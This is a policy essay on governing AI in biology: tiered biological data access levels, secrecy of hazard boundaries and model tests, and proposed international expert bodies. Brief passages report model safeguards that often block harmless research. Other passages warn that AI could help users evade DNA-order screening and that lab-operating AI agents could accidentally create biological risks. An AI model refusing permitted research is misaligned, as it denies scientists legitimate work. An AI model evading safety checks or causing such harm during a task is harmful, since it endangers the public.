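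In the secure systems, called trusted research environments, researchers send their code to the data and can take out only results that have passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY already does this with health records. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that nobody has yet shown that the approach works for large AI training runs. They also propose stopping researchers from taking away models trained on the most hazardous data.

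According to the proposal, the "vast majority" of biological data would stay at BDL-0, but it gives no percentage. A plant breeder or cancer researcher might never encounter the restrictions, but a virologist would meet them constantly, because BDL-1 could cover the genome sequence of almost any animal virus. The scheme applies only to newly created data, so everything already in public databases would stay open.

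### Does withholding data work?

The best evidence comes from developers who left virus data out of their models' training. The protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus tasks after its developers excluded viral proteins. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, predicted the properties of human viruses poorly after its developers excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. Some of the BDL researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. It got better at predicting sequences outside its training data, and at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would evade immunity.

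These results show that data matters, but they give weaker support for the BDL scheme. The additional training used the kind of sequences that the scheme would leave open because they already exist. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the next dangerous abilities will depend instead on data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, which scientists have produced in much smaller quantities. They concede that several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and reproduce, and that the framework would need revision if models can learn enough that way.

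Excluding data also makes a model less useful. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes excluding large swaths of data as the main option for keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model, but notes that the most competitive AI systems are built on enormous volumes of data. One hoped-for benefit of the BDL proposal is that developers could release open models with less worry if outsiders could not get the data needed to retrain them for harm.

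Pannu responds to the uncertainty by arguing that people keep failing to predict what AI will be able to do. She told Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that it was worth trying to prevent the worst outcomes even without knowing when they might happen. This is a good argument for cheap precautions but a weaker one for expensive ones. The argument also does not apply equally to every adversary. A RAND strategy from August 2026, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, warns that states and other well-resourced groups might be immune to access controls. A government with its own virology laboratories could produce the data itself.

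### The burden on research

Bloomfield and colleagues consider earlier American rules too vague because they ask scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. But each of their own restricted levels covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system a particular capability. They describe the levels as a first draft and expect a later body to replace such phrases with objective rules that specify virus families and quantities of data. Until then, two careful universities could assign the same dataset to different levels.

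Delay is a more familiar problem. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already has committees that decide who may see sensitive genetic data. They can take months, and scientists complain that some decisions look arbitrary. The BDL proposal therefore includes guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to an independent body. Under the proposal, the US Congress would also fund a secure computing platform that small laboratories could use.

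Delay would do the most harm in an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), written at the University of Virginia, applies the scheme to January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, and vaccine companies were using early laboratory data to choose their designs before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Some of that data might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The BDL proposal would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but a panel would have had to do so before anyone knew how significant this one was. A safer rule might be to leave data on any virus newly found in people open by default, and let the panel close particular datasets. That would leave more of the dangerous data open, but closing too much could cause deaths within weeks.

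Both schemes grade data or models by potential harm and have no matching scale for benefit. Lu and Lewis (2025), in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, call the usual focus on dual-use risk reactive and want governments to invest in the benefits as well. Controlled sharing could provide some of these benefits if it came with better data. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* presents secure, tiered data-sharing as also useful to science, because models need large amounts of accurate, well-labelled data.

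Researchers in poorer countries have the most to lose from a badly run scheme. In a related article in Science, quoted by Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), the scientists who made the BDL proposal wrote that governments should make sure biosecurity concerns do not exclude researchers from "less wealthy institutions or nations". But the platform they want Congress to fund is for laboratories following American rules, and they describe no equivalent for laboratories in countries such as Uganda.

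### Who endorsed the levels and who would maintain them

According to the paper proposing the framework, an international group of more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, the 1975 meeting in California where geneticists agreed on precautions for their research. The group supported the principle of controlling some data but did not endorse the five levels, although Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes a working group at the same event that favoured different rules for each stage of developing AI tools for biology, starting with access to data.

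A new American agency, the Pathogen Data Board, would maintain the levels. It would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, using a simple tool from the Board. Local or regional committees would then check the classification, and the Board would handle the most worrying cases. Under the proposal, the Board would be independent of the NIH because a funder may be too close to the research it pays for. The rules would also cover privately funded scientists.

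Such a board would have plenty of biological expertise and could revise the levels without waiting for a treaty, but it would have no legitimacy outside the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect countries to reach agreement eventually, as happened with sharing data from the Human Genome Project. That comparison is optimistic, because this scheme would require countries to withhold data rather than share it. Coordination is difficult even within the United States, where federal agencies use incompatible data agreements that Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, wants to replace with one tiered framework.

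### Why a precise boundary is hard to publish

Objective rules would make the levels fairer but also more useful to an attacker. A public document naming the virus families and types of data in BDL-4 would rank datasets by their value to someone building a dangerous model. This matters less if the reader can't get what the document describes. Someone who learns that a dataset is in BDL-4 would still have to pass the screening to use it, whereas someone who reads a detailed list of questions that chatbots must refuse could put those questions to an open model with no safeguards. Data rules can therefore probably be more explicit in public than rules about a model's answers.

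A secret boundary would avoid this problem but would be hard to defend to the countries subject to it. If an international body told a laboratory in Lagos that AI models would not help with part of its work, and that the reasons were confidential, Nigeria's government could not tell whether the restriction reflected a real hazard or an overcautious guess. The secrecy would also seem to confirm the suspicion that biological controls exist partly to deny technology to poorer countries. Scientists could not point out mistakes, which is how most technical rules improve.

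Test results raise the same conflict. Pannu and colleagues report that some companies withhold the content of their biological tests because of information hazards. Another good reason to withhold questions is that a developer could train a model on published ones, even by accident, and its score would then mean very little. But readers who can't see the questions can't judge whether the test was any good. Governments also keep some tests secret. In October 2024, a US national security memorandum directed the Defense Department to advance classified tests of how far AI models could worsen biological threats.

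Much of the boundary could still be public. The 13 outcomes were in a published US policy before Pannu and colleagues used them, and the general definitions of the five levels are also in print. A testing body could publish its methods, its testers' qualifications and its overall finding, while keeping the questions and the model's answers secret. Experts at a June 2025 meeting in Washington suggested a similar division, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). They wanted public findings for democratic accountability, and protected channels for sharing sensitive details with selected people.

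### Sharing secrets with a few people

International bodies have some experience with closed annexes. When the OPCW reported on the Salisbury poisoning in April 2018, it published a short summary confirming Britain's identification of the poison. It put the chemical's name and structure in a classified report, where member states could check them. Russia had access as a member state, but it was unlikely to learn much because the weapon was of Soviet origin. Sending every government a closed annex on new biological hazards could help a secret weapons programme, but leaving a government out would give it a reason to reject the findings.

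Vetted reviewers can read material that is too sensitive to publish. In 2011 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, examined two unpublished studies of bird flu and recommended that journals leave out some of the details. A meeting of specialists convened by WHO in February 2012 preferred full publication, partly because there was no practical way to give the details only to people with a legitimate need. The US board reversed its advice after reading revised versions, and both studies appeared in full that year. Finding trustworthy reviewers had been fairly easy, but nobody had built a system for sharing the details with the researchers who needed them. The secure environments in the BDL scheme could provide one.

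Confidential agreements between developers and public institutes are the newest compromise. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after their release. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Steph Guerra, lead author of the RAND strategy, explains that she helped build the government's capacity at NIST to test AI models for national security risks. Britain set up its own institute in 2023, with chemical and biological abilities among its priorities. It has released Inspect, a free software framework for testing chatbots, so other countries can use the same tools without seeing the institute's most sensitive test questions.

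These agreements give government specialists a much better view than outside scientists have, but they are voluntary and mostly help the governments that sign them. A government without an institute has to trust an American or British summary, just as it now has to trust the company's. Pannu and colleagues propose a secure system through which developers could share their biological tests with one another and "their respective governments". For most of the leading developers, that would mean the United States or China. An expert body could ask for a few reviewers from other regions to inspect the tests under the same confidentiality rules and report publicly on whether they were sound. Developers might well refuse at first, since each additional reviewer could leak the tests.

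Less would need to stay secret if biological AI tools checked their users instead of their users' questions. *Know your scientist* proposes a system modelled on banks' customer checks, in which research institutions vouch for people who want to use the tools. Software would still screen the answers and look for suspicious patterns over time. The rules about who qualifies could be entirely public, because they would contain no information about how to cause harm. Governments could also negotiate them more easily than a list of dangerous questions. But a scientist at a small start-up, or at a university unknown to the tool's host, might have nobody the host trusts to vouch for them.

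## Proposals for an expert body on AI and biology

Nobody appears to have published a plan for a permanent international body on AI and biology that specifies its members, host and budget. The closest is NTI's 2024 white paper, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* ("AIxBio" is shorthand for the overlap between AI and biology). Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are negotiating a scientific body that could consider AI, and American researchers have proposed a national board for pathogen data. Other groups have asked governments to consider new institutions, usually in a sentence or two.

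### The 2024 white paper

NTI argued that people working on the biological risks of AI had no international platform, and that a handful of mostly Western companies and organisations were developing safeguards without an overall strategy. It thought every country had a stake in those safeguards, including countries that did not build AI. One participant in the early discussions said the risks "will come for free", while a country would need years of investment to benefit from AI.

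Members of the proposed forum would try to agree on the risks and benefits, guide research on reducing the risks, and pass on tools and good practice. The forum would cover chatbots, specialised biological design tools and automated laboratories.

To choose a structure, NTI compared seven existing organisations, including the World Economic Forum; the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets aviation standards; and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent foundation that develops biosecurity tools. Its most common criticism, made of five of the seven, was that they did not set standards. NTI did not include the IPCC or the OPCW in the comparison. It seems to have wanted an organisation to build safeguards more than one to review evidence or decide what is too dangerous.

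It recommended that the forum start as an independent non-profit organisation, with both companies and the public sector represented in its governance. It also described three possible long-term homes for the forum.

| Long-term home | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A UN agency or other standard-setting body, similar to ICAO | Credibility, and a seat for almost every country | ICAO takes about two years to develop a standard |
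| An independent international organisation | Speed, and a focus on AI and biology | Limited influence on global norms |
| An existing AI initiative such as the Partnership on AI | Already brings companies and experts together | No focus on biosecurity, and less reach than a UN agency |

The ICAO option was the most ambitious. All 193 member countries can attend ICAO's assembly, but a smaller elected council, which includes the states of "chief importance" in air transport, makes decisions between assemblies and sets the work of ICAO's independent experts. NTI suggested that a similar council could draw on the experience of the countries that develop the most AI. This might help keep the United States and China involved, but it would also formalise the dominance by a few countries that Pakistan's delegate complained about in Geneva.

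NTI doubted that governments would agree to a new UN body on AI in the political climate of the time. It thought an independent forum was more feasible for the foreseeable future, with support from a "coalition of the willing" that could grow. NTI was partly wrong, because the General Assembly has since created the UN Panel. But governments have quarrelled over the Panel even though it cannot set standards, so NTI's caution still looks reasonable for any body with more power.

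NTI's white paper leaves out most of what a government would want to know before joining the forum, including how many members it would have, who would choose them, how they would report disagreements and what the forum would cost.

### The Forum in 2026

NTI presented the white paper at a meeting where experts supported the plan and recommended ways to run the forum. The forum now has more than 25 members, according to NTI's page *AIxBio Global Forum*, which names 19 who wanted to publicise their participation. They include Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation with offices in China and Singapore, and Oyewale Tomori of the African Center of Excellence for Genomics of Infectious Diseases.

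The Forum is strong on expertise. NTI gives an affiliation for 17 of the 19, and eight of those work for organisations concerned mainly with biology, health or biosecurity, a far larger share than on the UN Panel. It is much weaker on legitimacy, because NTI assembled it and no government appointed anyone to it.

The Forum began with two working groups, one on biological design tools and one on horizon scanning (regularly reviewing what new technology may make possible). They met online on 25 September and 17 October, probably in 2025, and NTI reported that more than 50 experts took part, including some from major AI companies. The groups pass their work to the full Forum, which can issue statements and recommendations.

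In the white paper, NTI aimed for the Forum to become an independent organisation with its own staff within two or three years, which would mean 2026 or 2027. In August 2026, people who wanted to join the Forum's newest working group still had to write to NTI, which decided whether they were suitable. The Forum can't yet claim the independence that NTI considered essential to winning the trust of industry and governments.

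### The July 2025 statement

The Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* came out in July 2025. More than 35 experts had signed it when NTI announced it in *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, and the published list has 40 names. The signatories include George Church, a geneticist at Harvard; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand; and Yoshua Bengio.

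Besides worrying about novices and about pathogens worse than any in nature, the signatories warned that AI could weaken defences against disease. It might help malicious users evade outbreak detection systems, for example, or the checks that companies make on orders for synthetic DNA. An expert body would need to consider this risk separately, because a definition of hazards that covered only dangerous pathogens could miss help with defeating a detection system.

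The signatories also worried that AI agents that plan experiments, interpret the results and are starting to operate laboratory equipment might accidentally create biological risks while pursuing a legitimate scientific aim. Company filters that look for malicious requests would be poorly suited to this problem, because the requests would not be malicious.

Alongside the statement's general call for governance mechanisms, NTI recommended that governments and private donors pay for research on safeguards, that funders of biology consider biosecurity when they award grants, and that governments encourage good practice through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives. Neither document proposes an expert body.

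This is probably how 40 people from such different institutions could agree. The statement is good evidence that leading scientists in China and the United States describe the risk in similar terms, but it is almost no use to a company deciding whether to answer a particular virology question.

There was little response from AI laboratories. One signatory, Anjali Gopal, worked for Anthropic, but the list gives affiliations only for identification, so her signature did not commit the company. No signatory lists OpenAI or Google DeepMind as an employer. Griffin, the Google DeepMind employee on the Forum, did not sign, though he may have needed permission that he did not have. The closest government involvement came from a scientist at Nigeria's biotechnology agency and another at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose affiliations were also listed only for identification.

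### The horizon scans as a measure of speed

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* describes plans for a review of AI and biology every six months that also looks up to three years ahead. For each scan, the author draws on published research and company reports, consults about 10 to 20 experts, and sends a draft to the Forum's working group on horizon scanning.

Nikki Teran, a consultant to NTI, has written both scans so far. In *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, published in March, Teran (2026) described governance as falling behind and the next 18 months as pivotal. The spring edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), covers developments up to 1 April, with an addendum on models that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 8 and 23 April. In a short post about the spring scan, Teran refers to the US–China summit of 14 and 15 May as past, so the scan probably came out in May or June, one or two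 months after its main cut-off date.

The *International AI Safety Report* also came out about two months after its cut-off, but it is annual, while the scans are shorter and appear twice a year. Even so, a reader who relied on the spring scan in September would have found nothing about Claude Opus 5 or the restrictions on Fable 5.

The scans' main advantage over the UN Panel's first report is that they cover biology in some detail. Teran found steady improvement in protein design but few fundamental changes. RFdiffusion3, a free tool for designing proteins, runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. Large models trained on biological data still struggled to predict how mutations affect viruses. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, showed GPT-5 designing and running 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. But experts told Teran that most such laboratories could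 automate only particular procedures and lacked the flexibility of a human researcher.

Teran concluded that AI did not yet significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory work but gave substantial help with computational biology. This fits the trial by Hong and colleagues, and it suggests that developers should not assume a model poses little risk in computational tasks because it gives little help in the laboratory. The people Teran interviewed also said that model safeguards often restricted harmless uses. A body advising on what to restrict would need to consider these complaints as well as the warnings about risk.

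Several experts told Teran that researchers had concentrated on measuring what models can do without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. She writes that test results can't be turned into policy without such limits. A scan can show that a model scored higher than the previous one, but someone still has to decide whether the new score is too high.

Speed has some drawbacks. The scans have one author, so their judgments depend heavily on her and on whom she consults. The working group can point out gaps in a draft, but NTI has not described a way for its members to publish a minority view. A body that governments relied on to set limits would need one, though a twice-yearly paper for a general audience does not.

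The scans address a delay that participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable complained about in June 2025. One said the studies then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. The organisation's report suggested creating a rapid evaluation capability, meaning people and facilities ready to measure uplift and track it as models change. That would produce new evidence, whereas the scans can only summarise what others have found. But the suggestion was one of several options for US policy, with no provision for other countries.

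### Comparing tests across borders

In August 2026 the Forum gained a third group, whose work is closer to that of a technical body. NTI and Concordia AI convene it, SecureBio gives technical advice, and its members come from organisations in China, the EU, Britain and the United States that test AI models for biological capabilities. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) sets out the group's rules and plans.

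The group starts from the problem that two organisations can test the same model and appear to contradict each other. One may have run it at "high" reasoning effort and the other at "max", and testers do not always report this setting. One may also have given the model extra tools, or compared it with experts instead of novices. NTI plans a common reporting template to make such differences visible. The template would still not show whether two tests measure the same ability, so the group also intends to specify when results are not comparable and what further study would resolve the question.

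It also recommends that evaluators stop claiming more than their tests can show. A low score rules out an ability only if the test could have detected it and the testers had elicited the model's best performance. A test of safeguards shows whether they worked in one configuration, not anything about the underlying model. To conclude that biological risk has increased, a developer would have to identify who might misuse the model and which obstacle it removes for them.

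In the group's most interesting plan, participants would all receive the same finding, decide separately what they would do about safeguards, deployment or release, and then work out why their answers differed. Some may read the evidence differently, some may imagine a different attacker, and some may accept more risk. When experts disagreed about uplift from ChatGPT agent, outsiders could not tell which of these reasons explained it. An international body would have to identify the reasons for a disagreement before it could recommend a boundary, because more research can resolve only some of them.

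The group will stop short of recommending one. Its rules forbid it to test or certify particular models, endorse a company's safety policy or decide on releases. Participants may discuss only lawfully published information and must not share prompts, unpublished test data or weaknesses in particular models. Meetings are by invitation, NTI does not publish members' names, and nobody may attribute remarks to individuals or their organisations.

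These restrictions exclude the most important evidence, which is in developers' unpublished tests. They also probably make it possible for evaluators from Chinese and American organisations to take part, because neither could easily give the other unpublished results. The group could help a future body interpret evidence but not obtain it. According to NTI, the group will publish its methods and reporting conventions, which developers would be free to ignore.

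### Recommendations from INHR and from US–China talks

INHR, an organisation registered in the United States with a branch in Geneva, had spent longer on a similar exercise aimed at governments. With the American think tank Center for a New American Security, it runs a dialogue mainly about the safety of military AI, whose participants include retired generals and diplomats. In May 2024 the dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology. The group met online and in Thailand, the United States, Geneva and Shanghai, and published INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* in December 2025.

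Its 20 recommendations concern only harms serious enough to have a global impact. The group asked governments to train specialists, require regular safety tests of the most worrying models, and build their own teams to probe models for dangerous abilities. It said testers should not confirm a danger by making the organism. It also asked governments to adopt rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA and to consider when to limit the release of open models.

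Five recommendations bear on institutions:

- Two would give each country an official technical contact for AI and biology. It would connect national security, health and AI agencies at home, and deal with other governments abroad.
- One asks governments to consider a mechanism that would give members of the Biological Weapons Convention expert support on AI and other new technologies.
- One calls for international talks to "investigate" agreements, institutions or other measures against the worst risks.
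- One would make the sharing of information about threats between countries a permanent arrangement.

None of these recommendations amounts to a plan. The one on the Convention would add little to what its members were already negotiating, and the one on institutions calls only for talks about whether to create them. The national contacts are the most practical idea, because a government can appoint one without anyone else's consent and an international body would need someone in each capital to receive its advice. At present, a warning about an AI model might go to a health ministry, an intelligence agency or a technology regulator, depending on whom the sender knows.

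The document's list of endorsers is more impressive than its text on institutions. The 14 organisations include the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University in Russia, Ailurus Ltd in Britain and CECIDE, a trade and development organisation in Guinea. Russian and American institutions both endorsed it in a year when their countries' diplomats agreed on little in the Convention's talks.

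This has limited significance. INHR is one of the 14 signatories, no government signed, and the recommendations may not reflect the views of everyone in the dialogue. The Center for a New American Security helped draft them but, as a matter of policy, does not endorse documents. The work took 19 months from the group's creation, longer than NTI took to produce its first two scans once its working groups were in place.

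Two months later, the American organisation NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) reached a narrower agreement. Their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) called for joint international work to assess new biological risks, including those from AI. It also called for experts from different countries to write standards for overseeing dual-use research, which governments could then consult. It did not propose a host or a budget for either.

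NTI and CACDA agreed on one firm limit, that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. The limit covers only creating it, so AI developers would still have to decide which questions about mirror life a model may answer. This suggests that experts from rival countries can agree on a prohibition when the danger is extreme and nobody yet depends on the technology, but people already depend on most virology.

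Their statement covers only misuse by non-state actors. That is understandable in a conversation between Americans and Chinese, but it leaves the same gap as the UN Panel's exclusion of military matters.

### Objections to private expert groups

The people affected by this advice did not choose the people giving it. NTI selects the Forum's members and approves applicants to the newest working group, and INHR gathered its own endorsers. The UN Panel's members at least went through an open call and a General Assembly vote. NTI argues in the white paper that industry and governments will trust a platform more if it is free of political influence, and the Forum's members come from Singapore, Jordan, India and China as well as the West. This is a fair answer for a review of the evidence, because outsiders can check the work, but a poor one for a decision about which research AI models may help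 with.

Five of the 14 organisations behind the INHR recommendations also have a listed member on the Forum: Concordia AI, IBBIS, Sentinel Bio, Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the United Services Institution of India. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but governments should not count similar advice from INHR and the Forum as two independent opinions.

Donors could influence both the INHR dialogue and the Forum. Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, paid for the dialogue. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, endorsed the resulting recommendations and has a member on the Forum. In the white paper, NTI expected money from philanthropies or governments and promised to take steps to protect the Forum from the influence of any single donor. It also recommended financial transparency, but its page about the Forum does not list donors.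 The General Assembly requires the UN Panel to publish its voluntary contributions, and the Forum could easily adopt the same rule.

A harder objection is that none of these groups has any power over developers. If the Forum concluded that a company's filter let through too much, the company could keep using it. NTI hopes that practical tools and agreed methods will spread because people find them useful. This is plausible for how developers report tests, since a common template would take a developer little effort and make its claims more credible. It is much less plausible for deciding what filters should block, because stricter limits drive customers away. The white paper criticised other organisations for not setting standards, but by the summer of 2026 the Forum had not published a standard either.

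There is little sign so far that private groups duplicate the UN's work, which is the last common objection to them. The UN Panel has barely covered biological misuse, and the Biological Weapons Convention's scientific body does not exist. If both started serious work on AI and biology, the Forum might still help by preparing drafts and suggesting experts, much as the academy networks did in Trieste. Its scans could also give the Panel a regular summary of the subject.

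### The Security Council in September 2026

On 23 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting convened by France. Press reports of the meeting mention no request for an expert body, although the governments whose support it would need were present.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came closest to proposing an expert body on AI and biology. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he suggested "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked the UN Security Council to help build evaluation systems that keep pace with AI and to set common standards for testing models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he also wanted an international mechanism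 for reporting serious safety incidents.

The ban in the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, would add the least, because the Biological Weapons Convention already covers weapons designed with AI. A new agreement might make that clearer or encourage governments to tighten their own criminal laws, but it would not establish which questions a model should refuse. Common testing standards would have more practical effect. Specialists would need to write and revise them, which is the main argument for an expert body, though Amodei does not appear to have made that argument.

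Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions about AI, and he wanted publicly accountable governments to shape them. This is a strong argument for having someone other than companies decide what counts as hazardous, but the reports include no proposal from him for how to do this in biology.

Governments were divided on international rules for AI in general. France's foreign minister called for an international framework to regulate AI, Britain's said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and China's ambassador asked for better regulation and cooperation in emergencies. The United States objected, as it had a year earlier. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Council in September 2025 that his government rejected any centralised international control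 of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

In 2026 Kratsios said that bodies like the Council should share best practices and help countries build their own capacity, not create "a global regulatory scheme", as The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported. A group that compared biological tests and published reporting methods would fit that role. Teran had noted in the spring that remarks by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, after the May summit with China pointed to possible official cooperation on AI safety and biosecurity. But the United States also opposed the UN Panel, which only gives advice, so an advisory body on biology might meet the same opposition if the UN hosted it.
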